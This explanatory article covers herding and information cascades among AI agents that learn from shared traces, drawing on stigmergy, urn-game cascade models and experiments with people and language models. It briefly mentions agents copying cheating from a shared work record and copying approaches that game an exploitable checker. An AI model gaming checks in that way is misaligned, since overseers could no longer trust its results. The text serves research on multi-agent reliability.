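# Herding and information cascades when AI agents learn from other agents' traces

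## What it means for agents to learn from each other's traces

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as running code, placing a trade or posting to a forum. Many agents now work where other agents have worked before and can see the traces they left: a count of downloads, a file of notes, a test score, a history of code changes. Reading these traces can save a group a lot of repeated work, but it can also lead the whole group to follow an early mistake. Economists have studied this problem in people since the early 1990s as herding and information cascades, and biologists have studied a related problem in insects for even longer.

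In a small example from *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), four language-model agents worked on a parser, a program that reads structured text, and shared a log of scored attempts and a set of notes. In attempt 97, agent A made the parser reject certain labels that the input had not declared, which raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. Agent B then added the same feature to the version A had started from and got the same score. B had not copied A, because it had read the log only at the start of its session, before A's attempt was there. Both agents noticed the overlap afterward, and B filed its result as an independent confirmation. B then claimed a further feature in the notes, but A had last checked them before the claim appeared and built that feature too. Within 13 minutes the two agents had duplicated two pieces of work, and neither duplicate improved the best score.

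If B had read attempt 97 in time, it could have built on A's work, but it might also have kept extending A's design when a different one was better. An outsider who saw only the two matching attempts could easily have thought that one agent had copied the other.

### Traces and stigmergy

A trace is anything an agent's action leaves behind that a later agent can read, such as the log entry for attempt 97 or a chemical mark on the ground. Stigmergy is coordination through traces in a shared environment, without direct messages. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a nest without a plan or a leader.

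Theraulaz and Bonabeau retell his account in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. Workers first drop soil pellets at random, each carrying a chemical signal called a pheromone. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its scent attracts workers, who add more pellets and strengthen the scent, and a pillar rises. With too few workers, the pheromone fades between visits and no pillar forms. The location of the pillars depends on which heaps happened to grow large first. The abstract of *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction* calls the pheromone "putative" and the building process poorly understood, but a heap of soil is a trace even if it has no scent.

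Stigmergy can occur without insects. Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism* (2015) defines it as indirect coordination in which the trace one action leaves in a medium stimulates another action. Paredes García's *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) reduces Heylighen's analysis to an agent, a medium, a trace and a rule of response. For the termites, the medium is the nest floor, the trace is the heap, and the response is to drop the next pellet on it. For the parser team, the medium is the shared log.

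Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, also writes the loop in symbols. Let mₜ be the state of the medium at step t. Agent j takes an action a, and the medium changes to mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, a). Agent i then observes Oᵢ(mₜ₊₁), which may be only part of that state. If the observation warrants action, agent i responds with Rᵢ(Oᵢ(mₜ₊₁)), which changes the medium again. O matters in practice because an agent can fail to observe a trace that is in the medium, as B did with attempt 97.

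Traces also differ in how long they last. An ant trail evaporates unless ants keep renewing it, whereas a digital record stays until someone deletes it or it reaches a set expiry date. A bad entry in a shared file can therefore keep attracting readers long after the reason for it has gone.

### When copying replaces an agent's own evidence

A private signal is the evidence an agent has before it looks at others, such as the result of a test it ran itself. Herding is making the same choice as others because they made it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of theory, describes an experiment in which a few confederates stared up at nothing and drew crowds who did the same. The survey uses "herd" more broadly, for any sequence in which everybody behaves alike from some point on, whatever the reason. This would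 include a group whose members had all examined the same good evidence, so the narrower definition is needed to find out whether copying caused the agreement.

An information cascade is a run of choices in which each agent rationally ignores its private signal, so later agents learn nothing new from its choice. Suppose two agents, one after the other, have picked software library X. A third agent runs a quick test that slightly favors library Y, but it picks X because it judges that two picks outweigh one test. It would have picked X whatever the test showed. A fourth agent then sees three picks for X, but they reflect evidence from at most two agents. Herding is a broader term that also covers agents that copy others out of habit or while still giving their own evidence some weight.

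Lock-in occurs when agents keep repeating an early choice even though a better one is available. For example, ten agents might keep tuning the first design that worked while a faster one goes untried. In self-correction, the opposite process, a group's choices return toward what its members would choose independently, or toward the right answer. On Wikipedia, for example, a reader notices a wrong date and fixes it, and the next reader sees the corrected page.

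Heylighen's claim in *Stigmergy* that stigmergic systems generally correct themselves, because feedback is part of the shared environment, seems too broad. A Wikipedia reader can see the sentence that contains a mistake and fix it, but someone who sees only that 300 others chose an option can't see their reasons, let alone correct them. In the cascade models of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a wrong consensus can last indefinitely if nothing disturbs it, but because it rests on little evidence, a modest piece of new public information can break it. Whether a group corrects itself would then depend on whether it receives new information.

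Diversity collapse is a sharp fall in the number of different ideas a group is pursuing, as when nine agents start on nine ideas and a day later are all working on the same one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call it "entropy collapse" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* and track it among nine parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that share a forum and a store of code. A collapse does no harm if the surviving idea is the best one. But nobody knows beforehand which idea is best, so a group has to divide its effort between exploration, trying options of unknown value, and exploitation, using the best option known so far.

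### A choice, a score or a method

How much an agent can learn from a trace depends on what the trace contains. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues lists three sources of social learning: the actions of others, the consequences of those actions, and conversation. Similarly, a trace may contain only choices, choices with their outcomes, or a full method that another agent can reuse.

A download count or a list of earlier answers shows what earlier agents chose but not the evidence they had. An agent reading it has to infer that evidence, and the right inference depends on whether the earlier agents chose independently. A hundred independent choices are strong evidence, but if ninety-eight of them were copies, they provide only about as much evidence as two. The count is the same in both cases. The survey compares this with a setting where agents also see their predecessors' private signals.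 In that setting, the shared belief converges to the truth as the group grows, whereas it stops improving when agents see only actions.

When traces include scores, agents can see that a popular approach has performed badly. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), identical agents post findings, with reproducible evidence, to a log that they can add to but not rewrite, and scores from an automatic checker help them drop weak approaches. But only approaches that some agent has tried have scores. One unlucky result can deter later agents from a good approach, and then nobody runs the second trial that would reveal the bad luck. The checker may also be wrong or exploitable, in which case agents will copy approaches that score well even if they are bad.

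An agent that reads a full method, such as a working program, can run it to check that it works instead of trusting another agent's claim. It can also try the program on a new problem, change a part or combine it with something else. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study can do this because they upload snapshots of their code for one another. But an agent can reuse a program without knowing why it works, and it copies any flaws along with the program. Adopting a ready-made method also takes less work than inventing another, which may draw a group toward it even when its score is middling.

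Real systems often mix the three. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents read a shared survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard before each proposal, write up their chosen method, and post the result to a forum. If the agents converged, researchers would need to find out whether they had followed the leaderboard, the forum posts or the shared survey.

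### Agreement without copying

Same-model agreement is agreement that arises because agents share a model, prompt or data, without any copying. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that run machine-learning experiments. In one variant, six agents worked alone from the same starting program, with no sharing of any kind. Five of the six found the same first improvement, halving the training batch size, within their first two experiments. To someone who saw only the list of changes, this would have looked like herding. The duplicates used roughly a third of the budget.

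Agents can also converge because of the task itself. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a shared repository. The work divided easily while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Because the task caused this overlap, telling the agents to imitate each other less would not have helped. Carlini instead had an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that different agents met different bugs.

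A test of herding therefore needs a comparison group that cannot see traces. Suppose seven of ten copies choose option A when they cannot see the others' choices, and nine of ten choose it when they can. Visible traces then account for two of the nine choices, because seven copies would have chosen A anyway.

Cutting off messages is not enough to create a group without shared traces. In another variant of *AutoScientists*, agents may not communicate but still inherit traces from one another, including the best program and a file of dead ends. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can write to and read from a small shared store, and it uses two controls. One removes the store, along with a paragraph of the prompt and three of the four actions an agent can take, so any difference in behavior might come from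 those changes. The other gives each agent a private store with an identical interface, which makes the comparison much cleaner because only the sharing is removed.

Even a clean difference does not prove herding, because agents that see good evidence ought to change their minds. Abrahamsson and colleagues point out that counting how often agents read an entry does not show that the entry changed what they did, and that showing this takes an intervention. For example, an experimenter can plant a false count and leave everything else alone. If the agents then follow the count against their own evidence, it influenced them.

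### Measuring the effect

The most direct measure compares the sharing group's accuracy, or final score, with that of independent agents that spend the same total tokens, money or time. Otherwise, a team of nine may beat a single agent because it did nine times the work. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), on automated research agents, uses two baselines with equal budgets. One spends the whole budget on a single run, and the other splits it equally among four independent runs and keeps the best result. The four-run baseline is hard for a sharing team to beat, because independent runs also get several chances at a lucky start and spend none of their budget reading each other's notes. However, this baseline requires a reliable way to tell which result is best.

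An experimenter can see how far a result depended on early accidents by starting the same group several times under the same conditions and comparing where the runs end. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment on song downloads in which people could see what earlier visitors had chosen. When such markets ran separately, their popularity rankings had a very low correlation. Small variation between runs does not prove that the group succeeded, because copies of one model may arrive at the same wrong answer every time. Nine agents that share a log count as one run rather than nine separate observations, because each has influenced the rest.

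For diversity the usual measure is Shannon entropy. If a fraction pᵢ of the agents is working on idea i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If nine agents are spread evenly over nine ideas, each idea has 1/9 of the agents, and the entropy is H = log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If eight agents share one idea and the ninth has another, the large group contributes (8/9) × log₂(9/8) = 0.15 bits and the lone agent contributes (1/9) × log₂ 9 = 0.35 bits, for a total of 0.50 bits. If the ninth agent joins the others, the entropy is zero. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of ideas, which is nine for the even spread and about 1.4 for the eight-to-one split.

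Wen and colleagues have a Claude model sort every proposal into one of eleven families of method, then compute the entropy of the families across the active agents at each step. They leave out late stages with fewer than five active agents, which is sensible because four agents cannot exceed 2 bits however varied their ideas are. The result still depends on how finely the families are divided, since two different methods in the same family count as one idea. Entropy also ignores quality, so a group spread evenly over nine families scores 3.17 bits even if all its ideas are bad.

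These measures help determine when shared traces make a group of agents do better than the same agents working alone, and when they lock in an early error or collapse the group's diversity. The evidence comes from ten cases: the urn game; language models that see earlier trades or answers; language models that recommend songs with visible counts; groups that follow the majority when no answer is right; ant trails and the algorithms modeled on them; agents that share a writable store; bandit games (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs), together with shared files of skills; searches of a hidden landscape through a network of neighbors; teams of AI researchers that share findings; and cheating that agents copy from a shared work record.

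## The urn game: how sensible copying can lock in a mistake

The theory of information cascades goes back to two papers from 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose one after another between restaurants A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each also has a private tip that may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favored A. That tip cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% chance and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All 100 people end up at A, although anyone who had seen all the tips would be practically certain that B was better.

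Everyone in this line reasons sensibly. Ignoring her tip doesn't hurt the second person, but it hides the tip from everyone behind her. If she had followed it, the third person would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and the rest of the line would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality".

The restaurants are only an illustration. Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options, only one of which gives a reward, and some people in it have no tip at all. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simpler model with two options. Experimenters later turned this model into a game with urns.

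### The first four agents

A fair coin flip selects one of two urns. In the red urn, a fraction p of the balls are red and the rest are blue, and in the blue urn the proportions are reversed. The agents don't know which urn was selected. Each in turn draws one ball as its private signal, puts it back and announces a guess about the urn, which is the trace it leaves. Later agents hear the earlier guesses but don't see the balls behind them. Each agent cares only about getting its own guess right.

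Let p = 0.7 and q = 1 − p = 0.3. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here with odds. Before anyone draws, the odds on the red urn are 1:1. Each red ball drawn multiplies them by p/q = 7/3, and each blue ball divides them by 7/3.

Agent 1 sees only its own ball. If the ball is red, the odds that the urn is red are 7:3, a probability of 70%, so the agent guesses red.

Agent 2 hears "red" and knows that agent 1 drew a red ball. If agent 2 also draws red, the odds in favor of red rise to 49:9, a probability of 84.5%. If it draws blue, the two balls cancel and the odds are even. We assume an agent breaks a tie by guessing the color it drew, so agent 2's guess also reveals its ball.

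If the first two guesses are both red, agent 3 guesses red whatever it draws, so a cascade has begun. Even after a blue draw, the odds are 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3 in favor of red, and a red draw makes them higher. If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out, and agent 3 relies on its own draw, as agent 1 did.

Agent 4 hears three guesses of red, but agent 3's guess adds no information, so the odds from the guesses are still 49:9. Agent 4 and every later agent therefore face the same decision as agent 3.

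### How often the cascade is wrong

A cascade starts as soon as one color leads by two guesses. To find how often it starts on the wrong color, take the agents in pairs. The first two both draw the right color with probability p² = 0.49 and both draw the wrong one with probability q² = 0.09. With probability 2pq = 0.42 they draw different colors, and the next pair starts again from even odds. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is therefore

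q² / (p² + q²) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 15.5%

Cascades begin quickly, after 3.4 guesses on average. The probability that none has begun after ten agents is (2pq)⁵ = 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%, because the two agents in each of the five successive pairs must guess differently.

If eleven agents draw from the same urns but guess without hearing one another, their majority vote is wrong about 8% of the time, roughly half as often as the cascade. The vote does better because it uses every ball, while agents in a cascade ignore their own balls and copy earlier guesses. For example, if the urn is red, the first two agents draw blue and the other nine draw red, the vote is nine to two for red. In the sequential game, all eleven agents guess blue because of the first two balls. With a thousand agents, a majority vote would almost never be wrong, but the cascade would still be wrong 15.5% of the time.

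Even so, copying helps the agents who do it. An agent that goes by its own ball is wrong 30% of the time, and joining a cascade roughly halves that error rate. In this game, agents that share traces therefore do better than a single agent working alone, but worse than a group of independent agents whose answers someone collects and counts. The disadvantage relative to independent agents can be larger when one success is enough for everybody. In Banerjee's formal model, a large enough group choosing independently is bound to include someone who picks the rewarding option, while a herd of any size may miss it.

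The result is sensitive to how agents break ties. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent facing even odds flips a coin instead of following its own ball. Agent 2's agreement is then weaker evidence, because it may come from a coin flip, but two matching guesses still start a cascade. At p = 0.7, their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time. The later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Bernardo and Welch in which a few overconfident agents trust their own signals too much. These agents never flip the coin, which benefits everyone after them.

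### A small disclosure can break a cascade

The evidence behind a cascade is a lead of two draws, however many agents have joined it. Suppose the group has settled on blue, and someone draws one more ball and shows it to everybody. If that ball is red, the odds on the blue urn fall from 49:9 to 7:3. If the next agent also draws red, the odds become even and it guesses red. Its guess depends on its own ball again, so the cascade has ended. This is why economists call cascades fragile.

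When agents break ties by flipping a coin, the public evidence can be even weaker. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a public signal less informative than one agent's private signal can end a cascade of any length. At p = 0.7, a public signal that is right only 57% of the time would be enough.

The group may still fall into another wrong cascade afterward. If agents break ties by following their own ball, a group that was wrong and then sees a contrary public ball ends up right 59% of the time. A group that was right and sees a misleading ball ends up wrong only about 5% of the time. One public ball after the cascade has begun lowers the overall chance of a wrong outcome from 15.5% to about 10%. The 1992 paper gives similar figures for p = 0.75 and a line of 1,000 agents. The chance that the line ends in the correct cascade is 81% without public information, 86% with an average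 of one disclosure, and 98% with ten.

The same disclosure can do harm if it comes before the first guess. A public hint that is right 71% of the time is slightly more reliable than a ball, so if agent 1 draws a ball that contradicts the hint, it goes with the hint, and so does everyone else. The whole group is then wrong 29% of the time instead of 15.5%. A first agent whose private signal is right 71% of the time has the same effect, because agent 2 already defers to it. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues calls such an agent a fashion leader and mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, so the junior judges had no senior votes to follow.

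### When the group learns anyway

Lock-in in the urn game depends on every ball being weak evidence. A ball multiplies the odds by at most 7/3, so once earlier guesses have pushed the odds past 7/3 in favor of one urn, no single ball can reverse them. The survey reports a general result by Smith and Sørensen (2000) for groups in which everyone wants the same thing and sees all earlier choices. Such a group is sure to learn the truth eventually if private signals are unbounded, meaning there is always some chance of a signal strong enough to overcome any given odds. If signals are bounded, as the balls are, the group can stay wrong forever.

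To illustrate the difference, one of the survey's examples has each agent draw a number s between 0 and 1 instead of a ball. The probability density of s is 2s if the urn is red and 2 − 2s if it is blue, so seeing s multiplies the odds on red by s/(1 − s), which has no upper limit. Suppose the urn is red but the earlier guesses favor blue at 100:1. An agent whose number is above 100/101 still guesses red. About 2% of agents draw such a number when the urn is red, but only about one in 10,000 do when it is blue. A guess of red is therefore 201 times as likely if the urn is red, and it shifts the odds from 100:1 for blue to about 2:1 for red. So one well-informed dissenter can undo a consensus if later agents understand how strong its evidence must have been.

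In practice, though, the group may wait a very long time for a strong enough signal, and the survey notes that no data could distinguish extremely rare strong signals from none at all. Learning also stops if agents have to pay even a small fee to draw a ball. Agent 1 pays, draws and guesses. Agent 2 knows that its own ball could at most produce a tie, so it saves the fee and copies. All the others do the same, and the group is wrong 30% of the time, as often as agent 1 alone. For an AI agent, a private signal is often a test that takes tokens and time to run, so the standard game's assumption that drawing is free is optimistic.

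Lock-in can also fail because some agents don't see the others. Acemoglu and colleagues (2011), whose results the survey summarizes, showed that bounded signals are enough for learning in some networks of this kind. Suppose the nth agent in line sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees everyone before it. Only seven or eight of the first 1,000 agents are isolated on average. But each isolated agent guesses from its own ball, so a guess that goes against the cascade must come from one of them, and these guesses keep adding evidence. Isolated agents become an ever smaller share of the line, but their number grows without limit, so the rest eventually get the answer right. Learning fails if infinitely many agents can see only the same few early ones, because they all repeat whatever mistake those few made.

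Limiting what agents see does not by itself keep a group learning. According to the survey, if each agent sees the choice of one randomly picked predecessor, that choice eventually becomes more reliable than the agent's private signal. From then on, every agent copies and learning stops. To keep learning, the group needs some choices that are made independently of other choices.

Having the first few agents guess independently requires a fairly small sacrifice. Banerjee notes that people who don't yet know their place in line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing any choices. In the urn game with p = 0.7, suppose the first eleven agents guess in isolation and all later agents see everything. This lowers the later agents' chance of ending up in a wrong cascade from 15.5% to about 5%. The drawback is that the first eleven can't learn from one another, so each is wrong 30% of the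 time.

Showing agents how earlier choices turned out does not always prevent lock-in, because untried options have no results to show. In an example from the survey, option A yields either 1 or −1, and option B yields either 2 or −2. Early signals favor A, someone tries it, and it yields 1. If the signals about B are not good enough, everyone may stay with A forever, although B would have yielded 2.

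### Counting copies as evidence

So far every agent has known exactly which earlier guesses were copies. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied naive agents, who assume that each earlier agent chose using only their own signal. In their model, as the survey describes it, agents choose from a continuous range, so a choice can show exactly how confident an agent is. Rational agents would lose no information in this setting and would learn the truth, but naive agents become very confident and may be wrong.

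Three agents are enough to show the mistake. Let each one announce its odds instead of a color, with p = 0.7 as before.

- Agent 1 draws red and announces 7:3 for red.
- Agent 2 also draws red. It combines its ball with agent 1's announcement and correctly announces 49:9 for red.
- Agent 3 draws blue. Agent 2's announcement already contains agent 1's ball, so the right answer is 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70% for red. A naive agent 3 takes the two announcements as separate evidence and computes 7/3 × 49/9 × 3/7 = 49/9, or 84.5%. It has counted agent 1's ball twice.

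The error grows fast. If agents 4, 5 and 6 also draw blue and make the same mistake, agent 6 announces odds of more than 700,000 to 1 for red, even though four of the six balls drawn were blue.

Naive agents that announce only a color make a milder version of the error. After ten guesses of red in a row, such an agent puts the odds at about 4,800:1, but the correct odds are 49:9. This makes a cascade of naive agents much harder to break. One ball shown to everyone can end a rational cascade, but it won't change the guess of an agent who thinks the odds are 4,800:1.

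Too much suspicion of copying also causes problems. The survey describes a model by Bohren (2016) in which some agents see earlier choices and others do not. Agents with a roughly correct idea of how common copying is eventually choose correctly. Agents that badly underestimate it may become certain of the wrong answer, while agents that badly overestimate it have beliefs that fluctuate forever. If each trace recorded whether its author had first looked at other traces, later agents would not have to guess how common copying is.

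### People at the urns

Anderson and Holt (1997) first produced such cascades in the laboratory. They used one of two urns, each equally likely to be chosen. Both held two kinds of ball in a 2:1 ratio, but the majority kind differed between them, so a single draw matched the chosen urn's majority with probability 2/3. Students each drew a ball privately, announced in turn which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, added a version that rewarded conformity, and also observed substantial cascades.

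*Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) reports on a similar game with 96 students in Strasbourg. In each round, nine students guessed in sequence, with draws that pointed to the correct urn 2/3 of the time. On average, students followed the crowd in about 70% of the cases where, in theory, they should have. They went along about two-thirds of the time after two identical guesses, and almost always after more than four.

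The experiment also tested how fragile cascades are. Seven other students saw the same guesses but had better draws, right 4/5 of the time. With draws that accurate, they should always have followed their own draw, even against an established cascade, but they broke slightly less than 35% of the cascades. When the researchers paid students to state their beliefs, confidence in the crowd's answer kept rising with each further identical guess, including guesses that in theory carried no information.

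This looks like naive herding, but there is another explanation. Some students did not copy after two identical guesses, so later guesses in a run carried some information, and a run of six deserved more trust than a run of two. Koessler and colleagues can explain the behavior with a model in which people allow for errors in earlier guesses. Under either explanation, long runs among people are more stable than the theory predicts, and it would take more than one contrary ball to end them.

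The usual objection to the cascade model is that people give their own signal too much weight. This would keep cascades short, because a person who draws a blue ball and guesses blue after two guesses of red reveals that ball to everyone who guesses later. *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings* (Conlon, Healy and Yoon, 2016) lists four earlier studies that found this tendency and one that did not replicate it. But the standard game is almost bound to produce this finding because, as Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck point out in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, a player can deviate from the theory only by following others too little.

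Cavatorta and colleagues designed a game in which players could give their own signals too much or too little weight. Each player received a signal that was correct 70% of the time and decided whether to invest. Players saw how many earlier players had invested, but not how many had declined, and they didn't know their own place in line. A player who sees no investments should always follow their own signal, since they may be first. In groups of 10 and 19, players who saw no investments usually didn't invest, which suggests that they gave their own signal too little weight. But when players saw enough investments to justify copying (four in a group of 10), they copied less than theory predicts. People evidently don't have a fixed tendency to trust themselves over others.

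Conlon and colleagues let players see ratings as well as choices. Each player either bought a product of unknown quality or passed, and every buyer left a truthful but noisy rating. In theory, bad ratings can end a run of mistaken buying but not a run of mistaken passing, because players who pass leave no ratings. Ratings did break runs in the experiment, so each round had more cascades, and they were shorter. But the players' strong preference for buying outweighed the predicted effects. Without ratings, theory predicted about as many buying cascades as passing cascades, but there were nearly four times as many. With ratings, there were still 2.5 times as many.

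Once Conlon and colleagues accounted for the taste for buying, the excess weight on private signals became much smaller. A player that buys against the crowd may simply like buying. An experimenter who gives a language model a private signal likewise has to rule out that the model prefers one of the options for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

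## Language models that see earlier trades or earlier answers

In a market, unlike in the urn game, each purchase pushes up the price, so following the crowd becomes more expensive. Avery and Zemsky modeled this in 1998, and in 2009 Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment based on the model, with 32 finance professionals in London as traders. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper. The models herded less than the professionals, but largely because they gave too little weight to what other traders had done.

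### Why a moving price removes the reason to herd

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Traders act one at a time. Each has a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Each also sees the current price and all earlier trades, then buys, sells or does nothing. A market maker, who has no signal, then sets the price to the asset's expected value given the trades so far.

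Suppose the first two traders buy. As in the urn game with p = 0.7, the odds on the high value become 49:9, so the price rises to 84.5. If the third trader's signal is blue, the odds fall to 7:3, and the asset is worth 70 to that trader. In the urn game, a 70% chance of being right was enough to justify joining the majority, but here the trader sells because the price is above 70. With a white signal, the asset would be worth 92.7 and buying would be profitable. At any price, a good signal raises the trader's estimate above the price and a bad one lowers it below, so every trade reveals a signal and no cascade can start.

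This works only if the market maker learns as much from the trades as the traders do. In a second version of the market, there is an 85% chance of no news, in which case the asset is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. There is a 15% chance that news has moved the asset's value to 0 or 100, in which case 95% of traders have a signal about it. A trader with a signal knows that there is news, but the market maker doesn't, and so treats each trade as probably random. After two purchases the price has reached only about 58. A third trader with a blue signal knows that both purchases probably came from people with signals, and still values the asset at about 69. Buying is now profitable whatever the signal, so a cascade begins. It is temporary, because continued buying gradually convinces the market maker that there is news, and the market maker raises the price to match.

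Trading costs can also bring cascades back. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Romano (2007) in which the market maker pays a cost on each trade. Once earlier trades have settled most of the uncertainty, informed traders stop trading, so their signals stay hidden.

### Models that mostly ignored earlier trades

Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. Before each trade, every agent stated what it would do with a white signal and with a blue one. An agent that gives the same answer to both is ignoring its signal, so the researchers could observe cascades directly instead of inferring them from a run of similar trades. The figures below come from the version Hansen and Lee completed in March 2026 and presented that June. The figures for people are from Cipriani and Guarino.

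| Decision | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Traded against own signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

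The models followed their signals in 61–97% of decisions, against 46–51% for people, and made the same trade whatever their signal in 0–9%. In Hansen and Lee's preliminary draft from July 2025, which covered only three models and left out Claude 3.7, the ranges were 56–92% and 0–5%. None of the models herded in either version, because whenever they ignored their signals and traded anyway, they traded against the majority.

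The models' written reasons suggest that many of them used a faulty shortcut, although Hansen and Lee call following one's signal "rational". These models valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and at 30 after a blue one, then compared that number with the price. This ignores the information in earlier trades. When news is certain, the price often moves below 30 or above 70, and the shortcut then produces contrarian trades. One agent bought at 15.52 on a blue signal because 30 is more than 15.52, although four sales in a row had just driven the price down. At a price of exactly 30 or 70, the shortcut implies no profit from trading on one of the two signals, which explains many of the decisions not to trade.

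When news is uncertain, the price stays near 50, so the same shortcut always leads an agent to buy on white and sell on blue. This makes the models look almost perfect in the last column of the table, even though herding would have been more profitable in 37% of those decisions. For example, at a price of 62, after four purchases and one sale, Claude 3.7 saw a blue signal, valued the asset at 30 and sold, when the correct value was 83.

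Llama 3 fits this explanation less well. It mentioned the trading history in its reasons far more often than the other models did, yet it followed its own signal in 97.7% of decisions when news was certain and in all of them when news was uncertain. A model's written reasons may also differ from what produced its choice.

In a third version, the price stayed at 50, which makes the market equivalent to the urn game. The models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been more profitable in 38% of decisions. This is the reverse of Banerjee's herd externality, because each agent gives up the better odds of joining a cascade but reveals its signal to every later agent through its trade.

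Hansen and Lee also tried to make the models herd when it was profitable. Prompts that told an agent to act as a professional trader or a rational agent and maximize its payoff had little effect. Agents herded only when the prompt explicitly told them that herding was optimal at that moment. With uncertain news, they herded in 47% of decisions, while herding was optimal in 82%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency.

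These higher profits came with a risk to the market as a whole. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trades each, using the decision rates from the experiment. With agents that herded when told to, the typical market reached the true value faster, and three-quarters of markets ended within 0.13 of it. But a few settled on the wrong price, and the worst ended 99.99 away from the true value. With agents that followed their own signals, the average error shrank toward zero.

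All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old, and the 2026 version added no newer ones. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found similar reluctance in a stock-market simulation with other models, also fairly old. The researchers gave half of the agents a disposition to herd. Of the four models tested (Qwen, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek), only Qwen agents then became noticeably quicker to adopt the majority's trading style.

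### When models give way to others

In other experiments, language models do give weight to others' choices, sometimes too much. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in the roles of investment analyst, doctor and lawyer. In each trial, a model received one private clue, such as a patient's symptom, and the decisions of one to three advisers, then chose between two options. The prompt gave the same accuracy for the clue and each adviser, so an ideal reasoner would give every source a weight of 1.

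| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser | Chose own clue when evidence was tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |

The models relied most on others when everyone's evidence was weakest. It made no difference whether the prompt described the advisers as humans or as AIs. A weight of 1.55 only amounts to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. Each accuracy level also used a different story, so something about the legal task other than its uncertainty may have caused the heavier reliance.

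These models used other people's decisions, while most of Hansen and Lee's agents seem to have ignored them. One likely reason is that the prompt stated each adviser's reliability as a number, so a model could treat an adviser like a second clue. In the market, an agent had to infer what a purchase revealed. The advisers' stated accuracy also applied to judgments made without other information, so a model that followed two advisers against its own clue was weighing the evidence correctly.

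In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) did not tell models how accurate their peers were. An agent, usually GPT-4o-mini, answered a multiple-choice question, saw a peer's answer and could then change its own. The researchers chose the peer's answer based on the probabilities the agent had assigned to each option. The agent switched to a different answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the agent's second choice, 29% when the peer gave its least likely option and 3% when the two agreed. Switching was most common when the agent had little confidence in its own answer and the peer's "perceived confidence" was high. Perceived confidence was the probability the agent itself had given to the peer's answer, so the result partly reflects agents switching to answers they already found plausible. Descriptions of the peer mattered less. Agents switched 51% of the time for a peer with a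 graduate degree and 46% for one with a high school diploma.

The peer's answer came from the agent's own probabilities, so it contained no new evidence. Agents that switched to their second choice became less accurate on factual questions.

Cho and colleagues then had groups of five agents answer 500 difficult factual questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. Reading the answers raised the share of questions on which all five agents agreed from 13% to 56%. Unanimous correct answers rose from 4% to 18% of questions, and unanimous wrong answers rose from 9% to 38%. Groups that instead reasoned step by step, without seeing one another's answers, were unanimous on only 28% of questions, but they were right on 23% and wrong on 5%.

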